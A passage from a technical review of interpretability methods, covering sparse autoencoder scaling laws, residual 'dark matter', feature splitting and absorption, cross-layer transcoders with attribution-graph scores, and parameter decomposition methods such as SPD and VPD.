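| 16.8 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 1.07 billion | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| 24 trillion | 0.010 | 0.199 | 0.209 |

The row for 16.8 million is already an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues fitted the formula only to smaller dictionaries. They did train an autoencoder of that size, on 40 billion tokens, but left it out of the fit because they lacked the compute to train it until the error stopped falling.

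Increasing the number of latents 64-fold, from 16.8 million to 1.07 billion, would lower the predicted error from 0.299 to 0.250. The number of training tokens needed for GPT-4 dictionaries grew roughly as *n*<sup>0.65</sup>, so a dictionary 64 times larger would need about 15 times as many. Compute grows with latents multiplied by tokens, so the larger run would need about 950 times as much. The group also pointed out that the token trend can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually get almost no data to learn from.

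Letting more latents fire reduces the error only somewhat. With 128 active latents per token, the error floor is 0.177, and the predicted error at 16.8 million latents is 0.231. Lowering the floor to 0.1 would take about 105,000 active latents per token, but that figure has no real meaning because the formula holds only while *k* is small compared with the length of the activation list.

Gao and colleagues at first expected no floor, because a large enough dictionary could contain a latent pointing at almost every possible activation, and could then rebuild any activation with one latent active. They added a floor because the formula fit much better with it. The formula probably still fails at extreme sizes, but they noted that a dictionary with a latent for almost every activation would have no structure and be of no interest.

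*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also fitted power laws, this time to dictionaries for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts, here abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. The exponent rose from 0.12 with 16 active latents to 0.17 with 64, so the curve was steeper when more latents could fire, as with GPT-4. These fits have no floor, so extending them far enough would predict an error near zero.

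### What the number of latents leaves out

A dictionary's size overstates its number of working latents. Some latents stop firing during training, and researchers call a latent dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained at Anthropic, the dead share rose from 2% at 1 million latents to 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million, which left about 12 million working latents in the largest. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the starting weights and added a training term that revives dead latents, and only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead. Their dictionary was about half the size of Anthropic's largest but had more working latents.

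Larger models also contain more to explain. When Gao and colleagues held *k* fixed and moved to larger models of the GPT-4 family, they needed more latents to reach the same error, and error fell more slowly as they added latents. A curve fitted to one model is therefore likely to underestimate the error for its larger successor.

Reconstruction error is only a stand-in for what people want from a dictionary, so the OpenAI group also ran other tests. They used 61 classification tasks to check whether any single latent matched a known distinction, such as the language of a text. They also measured how well short text patterns predicted when a latent fired, and how many possible output tokens changed when they switched a latent off. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all of these tests. Raising *k* made the latents harder to explain by text patterns but better at the classification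 tasks, and each latent affected fewer output tokens.

Even so, the group thought that a large fraction of the random activations they inspected, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough. When the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's original activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of the compute. Later work with the SAEBench benchmark, random networks and applied tasks gives further reasons not to equate lower reconstruction error with a better explanation.

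### The error that remains

Researchers call the part of a model's activity that sparse dictionaries miss "dark matter". Some of it may consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would find, but some may have a form that no sparse dictionary can capture. In that case, the scaling curve would flatten however much compute researchers used.

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark split a dictionary's error into two parts. A linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error. The rest, which they called nonlinear error, seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant while the dictionary grew about tenfold. The total error can therefore keep falling for a while even if one part of it hardly changes.

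Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing a layer's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction could raise the model's loss several times as much as adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance may therefore capture less than 80% of what later layers use.

Gao and colleagues suspected that activations are a mixture of more and less structured components, with pure noise as the extreme case. As latents were added, the error on artificial noise fell with an exponent of only 0.04, against about 0.26 on activations of similar length from GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents at 0.26 but more than 33 million times as many at 0.04, so on any realistic chart the error on noise would appear to have stopped falling.

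*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) offers a different explanation, based on curvature. A latent is a straight direction, but activations may lie on a curved surface, or manifold. Cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, can form a circle. A few straight directions fit a small patch of a curved surface well but don't capture how the surface bends.

To test this, the group built 150 artificial manifolds and trained dictionaries of five sizes on each. The number of dimensions best predicted how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature best predicted how much error remained at the largest size, and dictionaries reconstructed the completely flat manifolds almost perfectly. However, the largest dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, and the group doesn't treat the remaining error as proof of a permanent limit.

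Gao and colleagues fitted their 2024 formula at a single layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues fitted similar curves to 844 public dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and found that the exponent varied considerably with depth. After the earliest layers, it dipped in the middle of the network, then peaked about five-sixths of the way through, within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. If GPT-4 has a similar profile, Gao and colleagues happened to study one of the layers where larger dictionaries help most.

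The form of the curve mattered even more. Most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, too few to distinguish a slow decline in error from a fast decline towards a floor. Six layers had enough sizes to estimate both the exponent and the floor. At one layer of the smaller model, curves with and without a floor both fit the measurements reasonably well but gave very different forecasts. Without a floor, the exponent was 0.12, so halving the whole error would take about 320 times as many latents. With a floor, the exponent was about 0.40, so six times as many latents would halve the error above the floor, but no number would remove the floor itself.

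The floor estimates are uncertain. The largest public dictionaries had the least training relative to their size, so some of the flattening may come from training that stopped too early. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the floor would remain with unlimited latents.

### Whether new latents find new features

Templeton and colleagues also found that more common concepts were more likely to have their own latent, a pattern that is easier to interpret than reconstruction error. They checked 100–200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, which had 12 million working latents, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens.

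If this rule extends further, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents. If 65% of latents died, as in the largest run, the full dictionary would need nearly 3 billion. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the group found latents for only about 60% of them. They thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding the rest in every layer with 2024 methods would take much more compute than training the model had.

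A dictionary can represent a concept without having a single latent for it. For example, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Counting the named concepts that have their own latent can therefore understate what a dictionary captures. The rule also doesn't cover concepts that people have no word for.

The rule also assumes that extra latents go to new concepts. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) examined when that assumption could fail. In their simplest case, each feature is either present or absent, and one latent captures it completely. The best use of *N* latents is then to cover the *N* most common features. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*<sup>−(1+α)</sup>, the loss falls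 as *N*<sup>−α</sup>. This α is a different quantity from the one in the GPT-4 formula.

With a circular feature, by contrast, one latent can cover a wide arc or many can each cover a narrow one, and every extra latent lowers the loss a little. Suppose such a feature occurs on 10% of tokens and its loss with *n* latents is *n*<sup>−0.05</sup>. The 101st latent lowers the average loss by about 0.1 × 0.05 × 100<sup>−1.05</sup>, or 0.00004. A latent for a new feature that occurs once in a million tokens lowers it by at most 0.000001, about a fortieth as much. Training would favour adding latents for the circular feature until it had about 3,300, and only then add one for the rare feature.

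More generally, if the loss on each manifold falls as *n*<sup>−β</sup> and β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would capture only about five times as many features. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single manifold took up so much of the dictionary that 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

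The total loss follows a smooth power law whether new latents mostly find new features or mostly go to features already found. The exponent is α in the first case and β in the second, but nobody knows either value for a real model. A straight line on a log-log plot could therefore reflect steady discovery or very little.

Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real dictionaries behave this badly, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. They estimated α at between 0.5 and 0.7 from how often latents fired in public Gemma dictionaries. β was only about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which would be the bad case. But real features also vary in strength, which fills in the sphere. When the group added that variation, the dictionaries stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Crowding should also produce many latents that point in nearly the same direction,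 but the Gemma dictionary they examined most closely had few of those. Crowding has not been established as a cause of the slow curves, though it is worth testing for.

### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts that smaller ones already had, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Other latents were new, such as a group for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. A count of latents doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of growth. The ten additional San Francisco latents may add real detail, but they cover a concept the smallest dictionary had already partly captured.

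Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described a less obvious problem, feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2025). They found a latent that seemed to fire on words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A separate latent for "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

The sparsity objective encourages latents to stop firing on some inputs that fit their labels. Suppose one latent fires on words starting with S and another fires on "short". Both are then active on "short". If the second latent's direction also includes the part that means "starts with S", it can rebuild the same activation alone. The first latent then stops firing on "short", an exception that its label doesn't mention. Someone who looked at its strongest activations would see only words starting with S and conclude that the label was right. Such exceptions are harmless for spelling, but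 they could matter a lot in a latent used to detect dishonesty.

Splitting and absorption might be temporary flaws if dictionaries kept improving towards one correct list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this possibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They defined canonical units as a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

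"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" first moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction when added, which means the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others were similar to latents already there and could replace them. The paper then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. It split a latent for Einstein into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger dictionary therefore fills gaps in a smaller one, but some of its latents are combinations of simpler ones.

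This is a serious problem for any estimate of the share of features found. Einstein could count as one feature or as three, and no dictionary size determines which is right. Leask and colleagues sensibly suggested choosing a size to suit the task, but this means giving up on a single end point. The more basic problem of matching latents was still open in November 2026 and is the subject of *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026).

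Even with a fixed dictionary, the latents that are active on a given token depend on the method used to select them. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* described an experiment that kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best few latents. At the same L0, the search usually reconstructed activations more accurately than the encoder. For the latent the team plotted, the two methods agreed fairly well when it was strongly active, but their weak activations were barely correlated. The team also found that dictionaries trained with more active latents gave better reconstructions even when the search could use only a few. Lower reconstruction error can therefore come from a better search through the same latents, without any new features.

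Work in 2026 also changed what a dictionary describes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported preliminary results for autoencoders trained on the average of the residual stream over a turn of conversation. A per-token dictionary with 50 active latents per token produces 20,000 activations for a 400-token reply, while a turn-averaged dictionary with the same L0 produces 50. In tests on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the per-token ones, which often match particular phrases. Turn-averaged dictionaries reconstruct an average over a turn rather than the activations on one token, so their reconstruction errors can't extend the 2024 curve,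 even if people find them more useful.

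## Transcoders and attribution graphs: scoring a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the model computed them. The transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained imitate the computation itself, from an MLP's input *x* to its output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

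Training a transcoder minimises ‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² plus a sparsity penalty on the latent activations *z*. The equations are almost the same as an autoencoder's, except that the target is the MLP's output instead of the input *x*.

Transcoders make the connections between layers much easier to follow. Each latent reads one direction and writes another. If an earlier latent writes (0.6, 0.8) and a later one reads (0, 1), the connection between them is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. When the earlier latent's activation is 3, it adds 2.4 to the later one's input. The activation depends on the text, but the connection is always 0.8. Between two autoencoder latents on either side of an MLP, the connection also changes with the text, because it runs through many neurons and the text determines which are on. Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret some transcoder latents from their connections, without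 reading any example texts. One in GPT-2 small connected most strongly to tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably fires on Polish and similar surnames.

A low error is less reassuring for a transcoder than for an autoencoder. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits to having underappreciated this when transcoders first appeared. If an autoencoder's latents each have one meaning and add up to the activations, they validly describe what the activations contain. A transcoder with equally clear latents and an equally low error may still compute the MLP's outputs by a different method than the MLP uses, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. It could then fail on unfamiliar text. Olah calls a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original.

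### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

Models often strengthen the same signal over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer will have a new latent for it every time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this with a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

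$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where *a*<sup>ℓ′</sup> holds the activations of the latents that read from layer ℓ′. At layer 3, for example, the prediction adds up contributions from latents in layers 1, 2 and 3.

The group trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, but its error was nearly twice as high, at 21.7%.

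Replacing every MLP's output with these predictions and leaving attention unchanged gives a replacement model. This is a demanding test of the predictions because an error in one layer changes the input to the next. The 18-layer model's replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

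Other groups report higher rates on other models and prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives 59% for GPT-2 small, with 79 active latents. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) gives 98.7% for the smallest of four Qwen3 models, on prompts from the paper's own tasks. The differences between 50%, 59% and 98.7% are not evidence of progress, because predictable prompts can raise the rate a lot.

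The result also depends on what the transcoders receive as input. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three tests. In the first, every transcoder reads the original model's activations. In the second, each transcoder reads activations that already contain the errors of earlier layers. The third replaces only one MLP at a time. A perfect imitation would score about the same on all three, so a large gap between them is a warning sign even when each layer's error looks small.

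### Building a graph for one prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas, or it could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. To find out which, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

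A local replacement model substitutes the cross-layer transcoder for the original model's MLPs and adds an error term at each layer and position. It also freezes the attention patterns, which set how much each position in the text takes from every other position, and the divisors used to rescale activations, at their values from the original model's run on the same prompt. Its output on that prompt exactly matches the original's, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is only because the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder misses.

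With attention and rescaling frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's activation function. The effect of one latent on another is therefore the first latent's activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and all the effects on a latent add up to its input. Suppose a "Texas" latent receives 1.5 from a "Dallas" latent, −0.4 from another latent and 0.6 from an error term. Its input is 1.7, and the graph shows three arrows leading to it.

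The full graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. The standard pruning procedure ranks the nodes by their influence on the answer, including influence through other nodes. It keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the total influence, and then the arrows that account for roughly 98% of the remaining influence. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. Lindsey and colleagues then grouped similar latents by hand.

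In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" latents excite "Texas" latents, and "capital" latents excite latents that promote saying a capital. Both routes lead to latents for saying "Austin". A direct connection also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", skipping the "Texas" step.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the group tested the graph on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" ones but had little effect on those for saying a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the group suppressed the "Texas" latents in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" latents taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step.

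Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind later repeated and extended the work on open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B also goes through "Texas" on a similar prompt and also has the shortcut.

### Replacement and completeness scores

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues use to evaluate a graph. The replacement score is the share of the prompt tokens' influence on the answer that travels entirely through latents. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens rather than error terms, averaged over nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more. Both scores count positive and negative effects alike.

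Suppose an answer gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error term, and the latent gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score weights the answer at 1 and the latent at 0.8, which gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67. The replacement score falls as chains get longer because it counts only unbroken chains, whereas completeness gives partial credit for chains with gaps. If error terms supply 20% of every node's input, completeness is 0.8 at any length, but the replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

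On one prompt about interviews with patent examiners, the 10-million-latent cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.78 and 0.37. Completeness was almost equal, so the difference in replacement probably comes mostly from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.80<sup>2.3</sup> ≈ 0.60 and 0.78<sup>3.7</sup> ≈ 0.40, close to the replacement scores. This check is rough because the scores and path lengths come from different prompts.

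Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts from ordinary text. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders was the biggest improvement in method, and adding latents brought large but diminishing gains. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores are higher than 0.61 and 0.80, but they are for different models and prompts.

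*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the model fixed (Qwen3-8B-Base, 36 layers) and changing how the transcoder chooses its active latents. A fixed quota of 10 latents per layer left 27.64% of the variance unexplained. Selecting the same total of 360 from all layers together lowered this to 27.07% and improved the replacement and completeness scores. These percentages are averages across layers, and the error varied widely between them. With the fixed quota, it was roughly 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

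People found the graphs useful less often than the scores might suggest. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they said this was hard to quantify precisely. They published the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The developers of the method judged the results themselves and stated no rule for what counts as satisfying, so another team could get a quite different share from the same graphs.

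### What the scores leave out

Freezing attention removes part of the model's computation from the graph without lowering the score, so even a graph with no error terms would be incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a latent that marks option B as correct, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

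The group replies that it chose case studies in which attention was not central. It also says that in many other cases leaving attention out makes the graphs essentially useless, and that attention is one of the most important problems to work on next. Other researchers have since proposed graphs that include it.

Error terms lower the scores, but scores averaged over ordinary text are a poor guide to the prompts where error terms matter most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with its letters scrambled, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the group could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They attribute the errors partly to dictionaries too small to have a latent for every concept, and stress that their circuits are partial descriptions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also found that error terms often prevented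 them from tracing the important circuits.

An attribution graph normally shows only active latents, but inactive ones can also matter. For example, Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed those latents, and has to guess which of millions of inactive latents to add to the graph.

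The scores also count a latent as explained whether or not anyone understands it. Anthropic's May 2026 update describes two latents that seem to be about the colour green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect, because it mainly concerns colour codes in computer programs. The team then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents within each of ten similar-looking groups by how likely each was to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each latent most strongly. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the tokens each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to.

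### Right answers from the wrong mechanism

Olah built a small example of an unfaithful transcoder. The original model turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using one ReLU for positive numbers and another for negative ones. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same two operations. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a special latent for that list, which let it use one latent where the faithful solution needs three. It became sparser by memorising the list, which the original model does not do.

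In this example, Olah could largely remove the special latent by also training the transcoder to match how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. He describes the work as very preliminary. He suspects that a perfect match would be undesirable in a real model, because superposition blurs these responses.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, found a more specific weakness in cross-layer transcoders. On a small logical model whose true circuit was known, they could rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour without the intermediate reasoning. The paper also found that widely used sparsity penalties can encourage this.

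Ameisen and colleagues used a penalty that depends on a latent's activation multiplied by the combined length of everything the latent writes. A latent that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2. Four separate latents that each write with strength 1 to one layer have lengths that add up to 4, so for the same activations, the single latent's penalty is at most half their total. Once an early latent is active, having it write to later layers as well adds less to the penalty than activating new latents there. In the transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained, the last layer had an average of only 0.90 active latents of its own, and earlier latents produced part of that layer's output. This may efficiently summarize a signal that persists through the network, or it may skip steps that the original model takes.

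A transcoder can get a better replacement score by skipping steps in the computation, because this shortens chains and shorter chains tend to raise the score. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the score to measure progress. On the Dallas prompt, for example, a transcoder could turn Dallas → Texas → Austin into separate links from Dallas to Texas and from Dallas to Austin. The California experiment supports the longer route, but it doesn't show how much of the direct link from Dallas to Austin exists in Haiku and how much the transcoder introduced.

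Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a case like this themselves. When the 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders show a chain of seven "Copenhagen" latents, and "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents that later reinforce each other. The cross-layer transcoder moves all the "Copenhagen" latents into layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read, but the graph no longer shows the reinforcement. The group says the cross-layer version is unfaithful if the original model contains that reinforcement.

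The new ICML paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. It is hard to say which is right without a known circuit for comparison.

*Circuit Tracing* measured faithfulness by changing the model and checking the graph's predictions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first latent. The paper also made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they had lower reconstruction errors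 and better graph scores.

Some successful tests are also less informative than they look. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next is almost certain to match the graph, because both come from the same fixed weights. A real test has to measure effects further along, such as the change in the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The group often had to push latents well below zero to change an answer, probably because the latents captured only part of the mechanism.

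Ameisen and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee the replacement model is faithful to the original. They hope that training on varied text and matching every layer, not just the final output, makes the replacement model less likely to use a different mechanism. Olah similarly argues that two sorting algorithms whose memory matches after every step are probably the same algorithm. The group treats a graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model. This is reasonable, but it means that researchers get a high score before they have evidence that the explanation is right.

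### Why the scores do not continue the dictionary curve

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 predicts the average reconstruction error over many tokens at one layer, while a replacement score describes how influence flows through all the layers to one answer. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on a single run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Averaging the score over 260 prompts makes it more stable, but it still measures something different from reconstruction error.

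The two measures often improve together, but not reliably. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found them highly correlated within each kind of transcoder, but the relationship differed between kinds. When they gave per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 an extra linear connection from input to output, the reconstruction error fell but the replacement score did not improve. This is probably because the extra connection also passes on errors from earlier layers, which does not raise the score. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, one dictionary had a slightly higher error than another (0.167 against 0.162) but did better on both graph scores.

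The replacement score also does not show how well the replacement model works as a whole. Shabalin and Piotrowski class the score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name. To judge replacement, they run the replacement model without error terms and compare its predictions with the original model's. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained one set of GPT-2 transcoders further to make those predictions match. The divergence between the two models' probabilities improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the unexplained variance stayed at about 23% and the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

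## Parameter decomposition and weight-sparse models

Parameter decomposition splits the model's existing weights into pieces, whereas a transcoder has its own weights. Switching on every piece gives the original model, but the hard part is finding the right pieces.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued for starting from weights in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They objected that a dictionary's sparse latents can still have dense connections, which makes the circuits between them hard to read. They also objected to feature splitting. If a layer only rotates its input, a transcoder can keep getting sparser by adding latents for particular inputs, even though there is only one operation to explain. Pieces that must add up to the layer's weights can't multiply like this, and the shortest description is one piece that does the whole rotation. Researchers can also split the weights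 of attention layers this way, whereas attribution graphs usually freeze attention.

The approach assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may lie in several layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all the network's weights. Moving the weights along that direction should change the output only when the network uses the fact. Researchers can therefore test a proposed piece by ablating it.

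### From attribution-based to stochastic decomposition

In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), Braun and colleagues train a set of components, each the size of the entire network, to meet three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, each input should need only a few of them, and each component should be simple, using few layers and few directions within a layer. For every input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then keeps the *k* components with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the output on their own.

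The group tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons spread over two layers. APD found components that mostly matched single functions, even when a function used neurons in both layers, but some handled two.

APD was impractical for much larger networks. Splitting a network of a million weights into 1,000 components means storing a billion numbers. The method also needed careful tuning, including choosing *k*, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. Gradients can also mislead, because they describe the effect of making a tiny change rather than removing a component.

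*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with each of these problems. Its method, SPD, uses much smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each belongs to a single weight matrix and has rank one, so it reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the output. If it reads (1, 2) and writes (3, 0), the activation (2, 1) gives a reading of 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and an output of 4 × (3, 0) = (12, 0). Instead of using *k* and gradients, SPD trains small networks to predict which subcomponents matter for each input, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the others.

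SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in harder ones where APD failed. But it splits a mechanism that spans several matrices into separate subcomponents, which researchers then have to group. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers and recovered a known two-step circuit for copying repeated text, though its evaluation was qualitative and limited to particular tasks.

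On language models, random removals missed damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for such combinations deliberately and found some whose removal made the reconstruction worse than chance. Their next method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because the initials APD were taken), makes this search part of training.

### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of subcomponents and a remainder:

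$$W = \sum_{c} U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

*V*<sub>c</sub> is the direction that subcomponent *c* reads, *U*<sub>c</sub> is the direction it writes, and Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

A separate network takes the model's activations as input and assigns every subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 on every token. If *g* is 0, removing any amount of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If *g* is 1, all of it has to stay. The remainder always has an importance of 0. The dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give for this network imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as in the model they decomposed.

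The importances set the limits for a mask *m* on each subcomponent:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always has a mask of 1, while one with *g* = 0.25 can have any mask from 0.25 to 1. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by its mask and runs the model with the altered weights. It then compares the new predictions with the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the masked model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is about 0.51.

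For random masks, VPD draws each *r* uniformly between 0 and 1. For adversarial masks, an optimiser adjusts the values of *r* step by step to maximise the divergence.

The choice of masks matters, for example, when two subcomponents cancel each other. Suppose that on some token, subcomponent A raises the score of the right answer by 3 and subcomponent B lowers it by 3. Removing both doesn't change the score, so a method that only removes them together would class both as unneeded. But removing A alone lowers the score by 3. VPD requires unneeded subcomponents to be removable in any combination, so it counts both A and B as important.

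Random masks would often expose a single pair, but they greatly understate the worst case when there are many pairs. One pair shifts the score by 3(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), typically about 1.2. With 100 pairs, the random shifts mostly cancel and typically total about 12, but an optimiser that keeps every A and removes every B can shift the score by 300.

The strict rule also excludes decompositions that are only lookup tables, like the special latent in Olah's toy transcoder. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a custom-made component for every training text. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and has an importance of 0 everywhere else, and one extra component makes the total match the original weights. This decomposition would score perfectly if all the unneeded components were switched off together, but leaving some of them partly on ruins its output.

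Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | KL divergence under the most damaging masks the optimiser finds |
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | KL divergence under random masks |
| Importance minimality | 0.0002 | High causal importances, so that each token needs few subcomponents |
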